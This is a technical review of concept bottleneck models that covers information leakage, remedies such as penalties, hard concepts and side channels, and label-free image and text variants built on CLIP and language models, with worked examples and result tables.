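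Subtraction can also hide leakage. If a model often gets a concept wrong, the errors lower I(ĉⱼ; y) and may cancel out some of the leaked information. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a different quantity, I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information the scores add about the output once the yes-or-no concepts are known. It can never be negative. All these quantities have to be estimated from data, which gets harder when a concept is represented by many numbers.

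### Penalising everything except the concept

The concept loss requires only that a unit contain enough information to predict its concept. As Almudévar and colleagues point out, a unit could even encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

Their remedy adds the reverse requirement, that the concept should be enough to predict the unit. For a yes-or-no concept, they set a target value of +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and penalise the squared distance between the unit's value and its target. If every example with fur must have the value +3, the unit can't also encode whether the animal is a cat or a dog. They also add random noise to each unit. In the earlier example, scores of 0.60 and 0.61 correspond to logits only 0.04 apart, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 would hide the difference. The network could move the two values further apart, but that would increase the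 penalty. The weight γ sets the strength of the penalty.

To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some image properties out of the list of concepts. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about these properties the bottleneck layer removed, beyond what the listed concepts revealed.

| Dataset | Leakage: standard | Leakage: strongest penalty | Task accuracy: standard | Task accuracy: strongest penalty |
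|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that reveal little about shape. The standard model's near-perfect accuracy therefore came almost entirely from leakage, and it fell sharply when the penalty removed the leaked information. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this drop is not a defect, because the lower accuracy reflects what the concepts can support. That is reasonable if the goal is a faithful explanation, but a model that names the shape correctly only a quarter of the time is too inaccurate to be useful.

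The penalty worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by more than three percentage points and removed hardly any of the measured leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult when the images vary a lot. Their measure can also miss leakage. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5% while accuracy stayed at 100%. The measure tracked the colours of the floor and walls but missed information about the shape, which was still leaking.

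In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) report a much better trade-off from a related penalty, which limits the total information that the concepts carry about the input. On the bird photographs, it raised the accuracy of a jointly trained model from 70.8% to about 72.7%. On the animal dataset, the changes were small and went in both directions. These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Almudévar and colleagues, who deliberately withheld 15 of the 27 groups of bird attributes, so their models had more accuracy to lose. A mild penalty can also improve accuracy by discouraging a network from memorising irrelevant details of its training images.

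### Yes-or-no concepts and side channels

A blunter remedy is what Havasi and colleagues call a hard model, in which the task predictor learns from true concept values and accepts only zeros and ones, not intermediate scores. To classify a new image, the program repeatedly draws a yes or no for each concept according to its predicted probability, runs the task predictor on each draw, and averages the results. Changing a score from 0.60 to 0.61 changes only about one draw in a hundred, and the task predictor could not have learned a code based on such differences because it never received them in training.

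Havasi and colleagues compared hard models with soft ones, which pass on the scores themselves, on the bird photographs. They counted a photograph towards concept accuracy only if the model got all 112 concepts right. The joint model with λ = 0.01 identified the species in 82.1% of photographs but got every concept right in only 0.1%. The hard model identified the species in 79.5% and got every concept right in 68.0%. This measure makes the difference in concept accuracy look a little more dramatic than it is, because even a model that was right about each concept 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 112 right in only about 3% of photographs.

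Some of the hard model's disadvantage came from predicting each concept separately. It may give both "fur" and "scales" a fair probability and then sample an animal that has both. A soft model can learn during training what such pairs of scores mean, but a hard one cannot. Havasi and colleagues therefore predicted the concepts one after another, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account. This raised species accuracy to 81.7% and concept accuracy to 81.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the hard models, because they had a two-layer task predictor and the soft ones had a linear predictor. The two-layer predictor also doesn't provide the readable list of contributions that a linear one does.

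Hard concepts can also leak information. In Mahinpei's experiment with random planes, even the yes-or-no versions became more useful as their number grew, because enough yes-or-no answers can identify an image whatever the questions are.

A hard model can't compensate for concepts missing from its list, so Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, which had 100 unlabelled yes-or-no units for the birds. When they trained models on only some of the concepts, the side channel closed the gap with the soft joint model. A user can also switch it off and get a prediction based on the named concepts alone. When it is on, the named concepts don't fully explain the prediction. Judging from the reported times, training with both additions also took roughly five or six times as long as training a soft model on the birds.

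Researchers disagree about whether people can still correct a model that has a side channel. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that side channels sacrifice this ability, while Havasi and colleagues found that corrections worked almost as well as in a model with all the concepts. The size of the channel may explain part of the disagreement. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, models with small side channels responded well to corrections, but some with large ones hardly responded.

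### Concept embeddings

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, let each concept carry more information. For every concept, the network computes two vectors from the input, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes the task predictor a mixture of them weighted by the concept's predicted probability. If a person marks fur as present, the "present" vector replaces the mixture. Because the network computed that vector from the image, it can still hold other information about the animal after the correction. Training includes random corrections so that the task predictor learns to respond to them.

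Concept embedding models combine high accuracy with useful interventions, but they leak by design. The user sees a probability for "fur", while the task predictor receives a whole vector, only part of which the probability describes. Parisini and colleagues found that these models also have interconcept leakage, which is not part of the design. *Measuring What Matters* reports that a concept embedding model had about twice the leakage of an ordinary concept bottleneck model on both leakage scores. On MPI3D, Almudévar and colleagues found that a concept embedding model held more information about the withheld property than a network trained without any concepts (43.2% against 35.0%).

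### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because a model without leakage has to be inaccurate when its concept list is incomplete. The paper recommends aiming instead for benign leakage, which does not interfere with corrections. Benign leakage must meet two conditions. The parts of the representation that an intervention leaves unchanged must contain all the relevant information that the concepts omit (sufficiency), and each concept's contribution to the output must come from the part that an intervention changes (localisation).

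To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalises the output error remaining when every labelled concept is set to its true value. The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units and the new loss identified 73.3%, predicted the concepts about as well, and improved when its concepts were corrected. The two models also relied on similar concepts. For an average species, they shared about 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting points. This comparison does not cover the hundreds of smaller weights, and the gain of 26 percentage points must come from information that the 22 concepts do not name.

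In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove that correcting a concept score can do any amount of harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. As an invented example, suppose the output is the sum of a concept score and an unlabelled unit, and the right answer is 1. The model wrongly scores the concept as 0, but the unlabelled unit has the value 1, so the output is right. Correcting the concept score to 1 raises the output to 2, because the unlabelled unit still adds 1.

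The theorem is compatible with the earlier argument, which included the caveat that benign leakage alone cannot guarantee useful corrections, because these also depend on the task predictor. A more practical objection is that the training loss covers only the case in which a person corrects every concept, whereas a busy radiologist might correct only two. Verghese and colleagues found that models trained this way could still get worse after partial corrections, especially when the concept list was incomplete. They added a penalty for any increase in the output loss as corrections accumulate. Together, the two losses made harmful corrections much rarer and less damaging with little change in accuracy, but neither makes the unlabelled information easier to interpret.

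### What carries over to other kinds of data

The cat and dog calculation doesn't depend on the input being an image. Leakage requires only a score that can take intermediate values and a task predictor that can use small differences in that score to improve its predictions. Mahinpei's experiment with the missing third concept used plain numbers as inputs. Havasi and colleagues found the same pattern in hospital records, where concepts such as "severe fever" determine a score that warns of a patient's decline. As they lowered λ from 1 to 0.01, the share of cases in which every concept was predicted correctly fell from 38.7% to 32.1%, while the accuracy of the warning score barely changed. The sequential and joint models also performed worse when the true concepts replaced their predicted concepts.

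How much a model gains from leakage does depend on the domain, because it depends on how much the available concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues express this as a completeness score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

which is the share of the available information about the output that the concepts contain. It equals 1 when the input adds nothing to them. They estimate it by comparing a model's predictions with and without its side channel. Checks on where a score comes from are also tied to the domain. A researcher can cover a bird's wing and see whether the model still reports a wing pattern, but this works only if the concept has a known place in the input.

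## Image classifiers whose concepts come from a language model

The knee and bird models relied on concept labels that other people had already collected. Most image collections have only a class name for each picture, and few developers could pay people to check hundreds of concepts in a million photographs. In 2022, researchers began getting both the concepts and their labels from other AI models.

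*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes choosing the concepts from detecting them in each input. In most of the systems below, a language model chooses the concepts. When a developer asks it how to recognise a lemon, it might list "yellow" and "dimpled skin". A shared image-text encoder then detects the concepts by scoring each image against each phrase.

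### Scoring an image against a phrase

The best-known shared image-text encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One of its two networks turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on captioned images so that an image's vector would be similar to the vector of its own caption and dissimilar to the vectors of other images' captions. The trained networks also accept new phrases, so a developer can measure how well "a red breast" fits an unlabelled photograph.

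The usual measure is cosine similarity. If E_I is the image network and E_T the text network, the score of image x for phrase t is

s(x, t) = E_I(x) · E_T(t) / (‖E_I(x)‖ ‖E_T(t)‖).

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. If an image has the vector (3, 4), a phrase with the vector (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96, and a phrase with (4, −3) scores 0.

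### From post-hoc to label-free models

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2022, keep a finished network and train only a new final layer on top of concept scores. The scores come either from concept activation vectors, which still require labelled examples, or from CLIP. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* that the CLIP version works only if the finished network is CLIP's own image encoder. The CLIP version was also less accurate than a standard model, reaching 56.0% compared with 70.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

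Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free method works with any image network. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. A program then deleted phrases that were too long, were too similar to a class name or another phrase, or did not match any training image well.

Next, they computed the CLIP score of every training image for every remaining phrase. They trained a linear layer on the image network's latent features so that each unit's scores followed the same pattern across the images as CLIP's scores for its phrase. They discarded units whose scores matched CLIP's poorly on held-out images. Finally, they trained a sparse linear task predictor, in which most weights are zero and each class uses 25 to 35 concepts. The finished model doesn't need CLIP, because the linear layer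 approximates CLIP's scores.

This was the first concept bottleneck model for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It classified 72.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original network and 74.4% for the same network with an equally sparse final layer and no concepts. On the birds, it reached 74.3% without using any of the dataset's attribute labels.

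*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) presents LaBo, a system that also takes its phrases from GPT-3. Its selection procedure favours phrases that distinguish the classes and differ from one another. The task predictor works directly on the CLIP scores, so CLIP has to process every new image. The language model's knowledge helps most when data are scarce. With one training image per class, LaBo was 11.7% more accurate than an ordinary linear classifier across 11 datasets, but with more images the two were about equal.

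Filtering by text alone lets through phrases that no image could show. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) gives the example of "loud music" in the label-free method's list. Its system replaces the CLIP scores with yes-or-no labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes, and drops any phrase the detector never matches confidently. It also trains the concept predictor on crops of the boxes, so that the predictor learns to use the right part of the image.

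A weakness of this procedure is that, for each training image, the detector receives only the phrases that the language model listed for that image's class. A concept can therefore be labeled present only in classes whose lists include it, so the labels partly reveal the image's class. The filter also lets through unsuitable phrases, such as "a loud caw" and "a trackpad or mouse" in the published list for birds.

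### Two linear layers collapse into one

A more basic objection applies to any model in which both steps are linear. Let z be the vector of d latent features that the image network computes. The concept scores are ĉ = Wz, where W is a matrix with one row for each of the k concepts. The task predictor is another matrix, V, so (leaving out the biases)

ŷ = Vĉ = V(Wz) = (VW)z.

The product VW is a single matrix that maps features directly to classes. Suppose W has at least d independent rows, meaning d rows none of which is a combination of the others. Then there is a matrix W⁺ such that W⁺Wz = z for every z. Setting V = UW⁺ gives VW = U for any linear classifier U on the features, so the bottleneck doesn't rule out any linear classifier, whatever the concepts are.

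An invented example with two features, z₁ and z₂, shows this. Suppose the best classifier computes 3z₁ + z₂. One developer uses the concepts "striped", scored as z₁ + z₂, and "winged", scored as z₁ − z₂. Another uses two words from Roman law, "magistrate", scored as 2z₁ + z₂, and "edict", scored as z₂. The table shows what each model computes for an image with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
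|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Winged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Magistrate | 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Edict | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both pairs of contributions add up to 7, the value of 3z₁ + z₂ for this image, and the two models also give the same output as each other on every other image. They therefore have the same task accuracy on any test, although one model's explanations refer to stripes and the other's to magistrates. If "striped" were the only concept, the output would have to be a multiple of z₁ + z₂, so neither developer could match the best classifier.

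High task accuracy is not evidence that the concept scores are correct, because a meaningless list of concepts would do equally well if it were long enough. The score for "striped" may still track stripes well. The lists often are long enough. The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, more than the 2,048 features of the ResNet-50 beneath it.

Srivastava and colleagues prove a version for shorter lists. They fill W with random numbers and ask how closely the best V can approximate a linear classifier with weights w. The average squared error is at most

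λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features.

In the proof, V can use every concept for every class, but a sparse task predictor cannot. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models with the same number of effective concepts, which is the average number of nonzero weights per class. The following accuracies are for models with five effective concepts per class.

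| Dataset and image network | Random W | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 68% | 84% | 89% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18% | 53% | 60% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25% | 31% | 60% |
| Birds, network trained on birds | 69% | 54% | 76% |

In the first three rows, sparsity makes the meaning of the concepts matter. In the last row, random concepts beat the label-free ones, so a sparse layer only partly prevents meaningless concepts from performing well. The network in that row had already learned to separate the 200 species, so even a random mixture of its features probably contains a lot of information about them.

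Sparsity also affects how much of a prediction a short explanation accounts for. Developers often show users only the five concepts with the largest contributions, which can leave out much of what determines the prediction. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's.

### Roman law and random strings

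Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested the collapse directly in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. They compared phrases that GPT-3 had written for the classes with words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law and with 2,500 random strings such as "yeoxs". On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear models scored above 85% even with the Roman law words and the random strings, almost the same as with the GPT-3 phrases.

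To fix this, they make the concept predictor non-linear by placing a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, between two linear layers. The mapping from features to concept scores is then no longer a single matrix that the task predictor can simply undo. With this change, random strings lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points, and its accuracy varied more between training runs.

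The ReLU is a real improvement and blocks an exact algebraic shortcut, but it does not stop leakage. The model still reaches around 60% accuracy with meaningless concepts, on a task where guessing would give 1%. The random strings probably work like the random planes in Mahinpei's experiment, since an image's similarity to "yeoxs" is still a measurement of the image.

The change also lowers accuracy when the concepts are good. Tapli and colleagues use distillation to recover some of the lost accuracy, training their model to imitate the outputs of a linear classifier that was trained directly on the image features.

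| Model on ImageNet100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear concept predictor | 88.0% |
| Linear, with distillation | 90.4% |
| Non-linear | 82.3% |
| Non-linear, with distillation | 85.6% |
| Teacher (no concepts) | 91.3% |

On Places365, a dataset of scene images, distillation raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, still far below the teacher's 47.3%. Distillation also risks leakage, because it trains the task predictor to reproduce a classifier that never used concepts, and the predictor can do this by exploiting extra information in the concept scores. Tapli and colleagues say their distilled models still need to be tested for leakage.

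With newer image networks, their method reached 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 65.1% for the label-free model. Much of that gap may come from the networks, since replacing a ResNet with Meta's Perception Encoder raised their own model's accuracy on ImageNet100 from 90.1% to 96.1%. A linear classifier on the same features reached 96.6%.

They also propose a way to check a list of concepts before training anything. For each image, they take the 100 phrases with the highest scores (after standardising the scores) and convert these into probabilities pⱼ that sum to 1. They then compute the entropy,

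H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ,

and average it over the images. If a few phrases stand out, H is low. If all 100 fit equally well, H reaches its maximum of log 100, or about 4.61. A second version averages the scores within each class first. The table gives the results of the first version for two encoders, CLIP and the newer SAIL.

| Encoder and dataset | Relevant concepts | Roman law | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
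| SAIL, ImageNet100 | 3.66 | 4.50 | 4.57 |
| SAIL, birds | 4.31 | 4.49 | 4.55 |
| CLIP, ImageNet100 | 4.48 | 4.48 | 4.56 |
| CLIP, birds | 4.46 | 4.42 | 4.54 |

With SAIL, the measure separates relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. With CLIP, it doesn't separate Roman law concepts from a list written for ImageNet, and Roman law scores as more suitable for birds than the birds' own attributes. Tapli and colleagues warn that no single threshold works for every encoder, but with CLIP the ranking is also unreliable.

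### Are the automatic labels correct?

Apart from the collapse, which concerns how a model uses its concepts, the concept labels themselves may be wrong. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, checked this on three datasets that have human or exact labels. They gave every system the datasets' own concepts, so the language model's choice of phrases did not affect the results.

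The first dataset, Shapes3D, has computer-drawn objects with 42 concepts, and the task is to detect a red pill shape. The second, CelebA, has photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict their recorded gender from 39 attributes. The third is the bird dataset, with 112 attributes. Debole and colleagues compared the existing labels with those from CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Each cell gives precision (the share of concepts reported as present that really are) and then recall (the share of concepts present that the labeller found), averaged over the concepts.

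| Labeller | Shapes3D | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The poor results on Shapes3D are surprising, because its concepts are plain colours, sizes and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings differ too much from the photographs in the labellers' training data. Grounding DINO's high score on birds may be partly because VLG-CBM queries only the concepts listed for an image's own class. The labellers are also small by current standards, and larger ones might do better, though they would need more computation for every image.

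Debole and colleagues then trained full models on these labels. Each cell in the next table gives the F1 score for the task, then the score for the concepts.

| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, existing labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Trained on LLaVA's labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
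| Label-free | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

The label-free model performs nearly as well as the standard one on all three tasks, but its concepts are far worse. On CelebA, every model does well at the task, even those with poor concept scores. Only VLG-CBM learned concepts nearly as good as the standard model's, and only on the bird task.

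The concept scores are safer to use as a ranking than as absolute values. Debole and colleagues describe them as areas under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5, but many models score well below that, which would be odd for this measure.

They also measured leakage with a new score. They sort the concepts from least to most correlated with the output, then train one simple classifier on the first few predicted concepts and another on the true values of the same concepts. If the first classifier performs better, the predicted concepts must carry information that the true values don't. The score is this advantage averaged over lists of every length, and it ranges from 0 to 1. On Shapes3D, it was 0.64 for the label-free model and 0.81 for LaBo, compared with 0.18 for the standard model. On CelebA, it was 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.99 for the model trained on LLaVA's labels.

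On the bird images, all the models with automatic labels had leakage scores of 0.02 or less, but these low scores don't rule out leakage. Each species has one fixed row of labels, so the predicted concepts have little room to do better than the true ones. Debole and colleagues themselves caution that a model with poor task accuracy will show little leakage on this measure.

Disentanglement measures how well each score predicts one true concept and no others. It runs from 0 to 1, and on the birds it was 0.75 for the standard model, 0.60 for VLG-CBM and 0.19 for the label-free model. Across all 75 trained models, it correlated strongly with concept accuracy (0.86). Bad labels therefore tend to produce units that mix several concepts, and correcting such a unit also changes concepts other than the one it is named for.

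### The encoder behind the recipe

All of these systems except the standard one depend on a model that has already learned to connect images with words, which takes a huge number of captioned examples. Photographs have these captions because people describe pictures online, but most other kinds of data lack them. This may be one reason more than 80% of the papers in Knab and colleagues' survey use only images.

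Chest x-rays are a partial exception, since radiologists write a report on each one. De Felice and colleagues used CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, on an x-ray dataset with no concept labels. The language model GPT-4o proposed the concepts, and CXR-CLIP filtered them and scored every image. The rest of the method stayed almost the same.

In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) train a small network that maps an image classifier's features into the vector space of an ordinary text encoder, using only the class names. The vector for "goldfish" lies near those for "fins" and "orange", so an image mapped near "goldfish" also scores highly for those words. They consider it impractical to retrain a specialised classifier the way OpenAI trained CLIP, because of the computation and captioned data required.

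Their task predictor needs no training, because each weight is the similarity between a concept and a class name. If z̃ is the mapped image vector, and the rows of C and U are the vectors of the concepts and the class names, the output is z̃CᵀCUᵀ, again a product of linear maps. Sammani and colleagues note that if CᵀC were the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to z̃Uᵀ, the classifier without concepts. The method also needs class names with informative neighbours in the text encoder's space, and a name such as "type 2" would have few.

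*AnyBottle* starts without captions, drawing its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses latent features as many units, only a few of which are active at once. It adds these units to the bottleneck one at a time, choosing whichever best explains the current errors. In principle, moving to a new domain requires only a different network and set of units, but its tests cover only six image datasets and two text datasets. The units also have no names. Discover-then-Name, an earlier image system that also starts from a sparse autoencoder, names its units by comparing them with words in CLIP.

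## Text classifiers built on concepts

Text was the easiest next step for concept bottleneck models because the concepts, like the inputs, are text. Scoring a photograph for "dimpled skin" requires a shared image-text encoder, but an ordinary text encoder is enough to score a restaurant review for "slow service", since it can turn both the review and the phrase into vectors. A language model can also read the review and answer a question about the service. The hate speech classifier in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses single adjectives as its concepts because language models are good at judging whether an adjective fits a text.

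Automatic scoring is especially useful for text because labelling it by hand is slow. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* that a person can see the colour of a bird's wing at a glance, but may have to read an entire text to label one concept.

### Asking a language model for every score

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's GPT-4 for most of the work. Its Text Bottleneck Models start with no concepts and add up to 30, one at a time. In each round, a program finds training texts with similar concept scores whose labels the model predicts badly, and prompts GPT-4 for a concept that would separate them. For example, two restaurant reviews might both praise the food and the atmosphere, but one gives three stars because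 the menu is short and the other gives five. The concept "menu variety" tells them apart. The program keeps a new concept only if it improves the predictions.

To score a text, GPT-4 answers a multiple-choice question about each concept and quotes the passage that supports its answer. The program converts the answers to +1, 0 or −1, and a linear layer computes the output from these numbers.

With about 250 training texts per dataset, this method averaged 89.6% accuracy on three sentiment classification datasets, compared with 90.0% for a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the same task. On six other datasets, it averaged 74.5%, compared with 82.3% for GPT-3.5, and the gap was widest for detecting fake news (75.5% against 95.0%). Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment divides easily into separate judgements, such as those about food and service. In a news story, whether a claim is true may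 depend on when someone made it, which a weighted sum of separate scores cannot easily express.

GPT-4 also scored the concepts less reliably in news. The median correlation between its scores and people's was 0.81 for restaurant reviews but 0.32 for fake news. One of the fake-news concepts was "fact checking", which GPT-4 had to judge without any outside source.

Ludan and colleagues inspected the concepts and found that 25% repeated an earlier concept and 15% amounted to doing the task itself. A bottleneck with a concept of the second kind predicts the output from a score that is already nearly the output. "Customer recommendation", which greatly improved predictions of Yelp star ratings, is close to being such a concept.

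The other early system, C3M, uses ChatGPT only to prepare the training data. Tan and colleagues started with a few concepts that people had labelled, such as "food" and "service", each with the value positive, negative or unknown. ChatGPT proposed more concepts and labelled the texts, and a smaller language model learned from both sets of labels. On restaurant reviews, adding ChatGPT's labels to the human ones lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 69.9%. Tan and colleagues then trained on weighted averages of pairs of examples, a technique called MixUp that makes a model less sensitive to wrong labels. This raised accuracy to 72.9%, about the same as the 73.1% of a standard model trained on the enlarged dataset.

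Both systems need one query for every combination of text and concept, so a dataset with 560,000 texts and 476 concepts requires 266,560,000 queries. Text Bottleneck Models also need GPT-4 to score every new text after training. For this reason, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, do not consider them concept bottleneck models in the strict sense.

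### The five steps of CB-LLM

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) present CB-LLM, a system designed to avoid this cost. One version classifies text and another generates it. The classifier closely follows the label-free method for images, which Oikarinen also worked on.

First, ChatGPT lists concepts for each class. The prompt includes the class name, four examples written by people, such as "overpriced" for negative Yelp reviews, and an instruction to list up to 100 more. This takes only one query per class and records which class each concept came from.

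Second, a sentence encoder, E, turns every text and every concept into a vector. The score of text x for concept cⱼ is the dot product

sⱼ(x) = E(cⱼ) · E(x).

The encoder processes each text once and each concept once, so the dataset above needs 560,476 passes instead of 267 million queries. Those passes took about 1.7 hours. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 of the texts. At that rate, the whole dataset would have taken nearly seven months.

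Third, a program corrects the scores, because the encoder's idea of similarity doesn't always match a person's. Let M(cⱼ) be the class for which ChatGPT listed concept cⱼ, and let y be the text's true class. The corrected score is

s′ⱼ(x) = sⱼ(x) if sⱼ(x) > 0 and M(cⱼ) = y,

s′ⱼ(x) = 0 otherwise.

Fourth, the concept predictor learns to reproduce the corrected scores. It consists of a pretrained language model, usually RoBERTa, and a new bottleneck layer. Training adjusts both parts so that the bottleneck units' values for each text match the corrected scores as closely as possible.

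Fifth, the program sets any negative unit values to zero and trains a linear task predictor on the rest. Sun and colleagues remove negative values because their meaning is unclear. A negative score for "great humor" could mean that a review doesn't mention humour or that it calls the film unfunny. If a⁺(x) is the list of non-negative values, training chooses the weights W and biases b to minimise

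average of L(W a⁺(x) + b, y) + λ (α‖W‖₁ + ½(1 − α)‖W‖₂²),

where L is the prediction loss. The term ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and penalising it pushes most weights to zero. With α = 0.99, this term dominates the penalty.

### Accuracy with and without the correction

Sun and colleagues used four standard datasets. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, and Yelp contains business reviews, both labelled positive or negative. AG News contains news articles on four topics, and DBpedia contains encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa on each task in the ordinary way. They also built a stand-in for the two earlier systems, using Llama 3 8B to label concepts in 1,000 texts per dataset.

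| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 0.9012 | 0.9312 | 0.9009 | 0.9831 |
| CB-LLM with correction | 0.9407 | 0.9806 | 0.9453 | 0.9928 |
| Llama 3 labels | 0.9270 | 0.9534 | 0.8972 | 0.9843 |
| RoBERTa, no concepts | 0.9462 | 0.9778 | 0.9508 | 0.9917 |

The correction raised accuracy by about 3.6 percentage points on average and made CB-LLM about as accurate as ordinary RoBERTa. Without it, CB-LLM was less accurate than the model with Llama 3 labels on every dataset except AG News, although Sun and colleagues write that CB-LLM was significantly better. With GPT-2 in place of RoBERTa, it was more accurate on all four datasets. The case for the similarity scores therefore depends heavily on the correction.

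### The correction writes the answer into the targets

The correction uses the true class to decide which concepts a text may have. For example, a made-up Yelp review labeled "negative" might praise the lobster but complain about the price.

| Concept | Listed for | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced | Negative | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Unappetizing food | Negative | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Delicious food | Positive | 0.50 | 0 |
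| Great value for the price | Positive | 0.25 | 0 |

The correction rightly sets the score for "great value for the price" to zero, since that score was positive only because the review discusses prices. But it also removes "delicious food", which the review supports, and keeps "unappetizing food", which the review contradicts. The correction can't fix a wrong score for a concept that belongs to the true class.

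After the correction, every nonzero score belongs to the true class. Anyone who saw only the last column could tell that the review was negative without knowing what the concepts meant. A task predictor could add up the scores for each class's concepts and choose the class with the larger total. It would be right for every text with at least one nonzero score.

To reproduce these targets, the concept predictor has to learn to identify the class. Its training is therefore close to ordinary training on the class labels, except that each label is spread over dozens of units. RoBERTa without concepts learns from the same labels, so it isn't surprising that the two models reach nearly the same accuracy. The gain from the correction is not evidence that the concept scores became more accurate or that the model reasons from the concepts. If a developer assigned the phrases to classes at random,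 so that "delicious food" might count as negative, the corrected targets would still identify the class, and accuracy would probably stay high.

This problem lies in the training targets, unlike ordinary leakage, so training the concept predictor before the task predictor, as Sun and colleagues do, does not prevent it. A leakage score that used the corrected targets as the true concept values would not detect it either, because the score measures only the information that the predicted scores add to those targets. VLG-CBM's image labels partly reveal the class in a similar way.

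The effect of sparsity fits this explanation. In an earlier version of the work, *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), making the task predictor sparse lowered accuracy on DBpedia from 98.3% to 97.4% without the correction, but accuracy stayed at 99.25% with it. The paper concludes that the correction works well with sparsity. A less favourable reading is that a few units per class are enough once every unit in the group signals the class.

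The concept scores can still be informative, because those within the true class keep their original sizes. A complaint about prices should still score higher for "overpriced" than for "rude staff". Sun and colleagues tested this indirectly by switching off the "overpriced" unit, which changed the prediction for 2,726 Yelp test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as calling something overpriced. The share among all negative reviews is probably much lower, so the unit seems to track complaints about price as well as general negativity.

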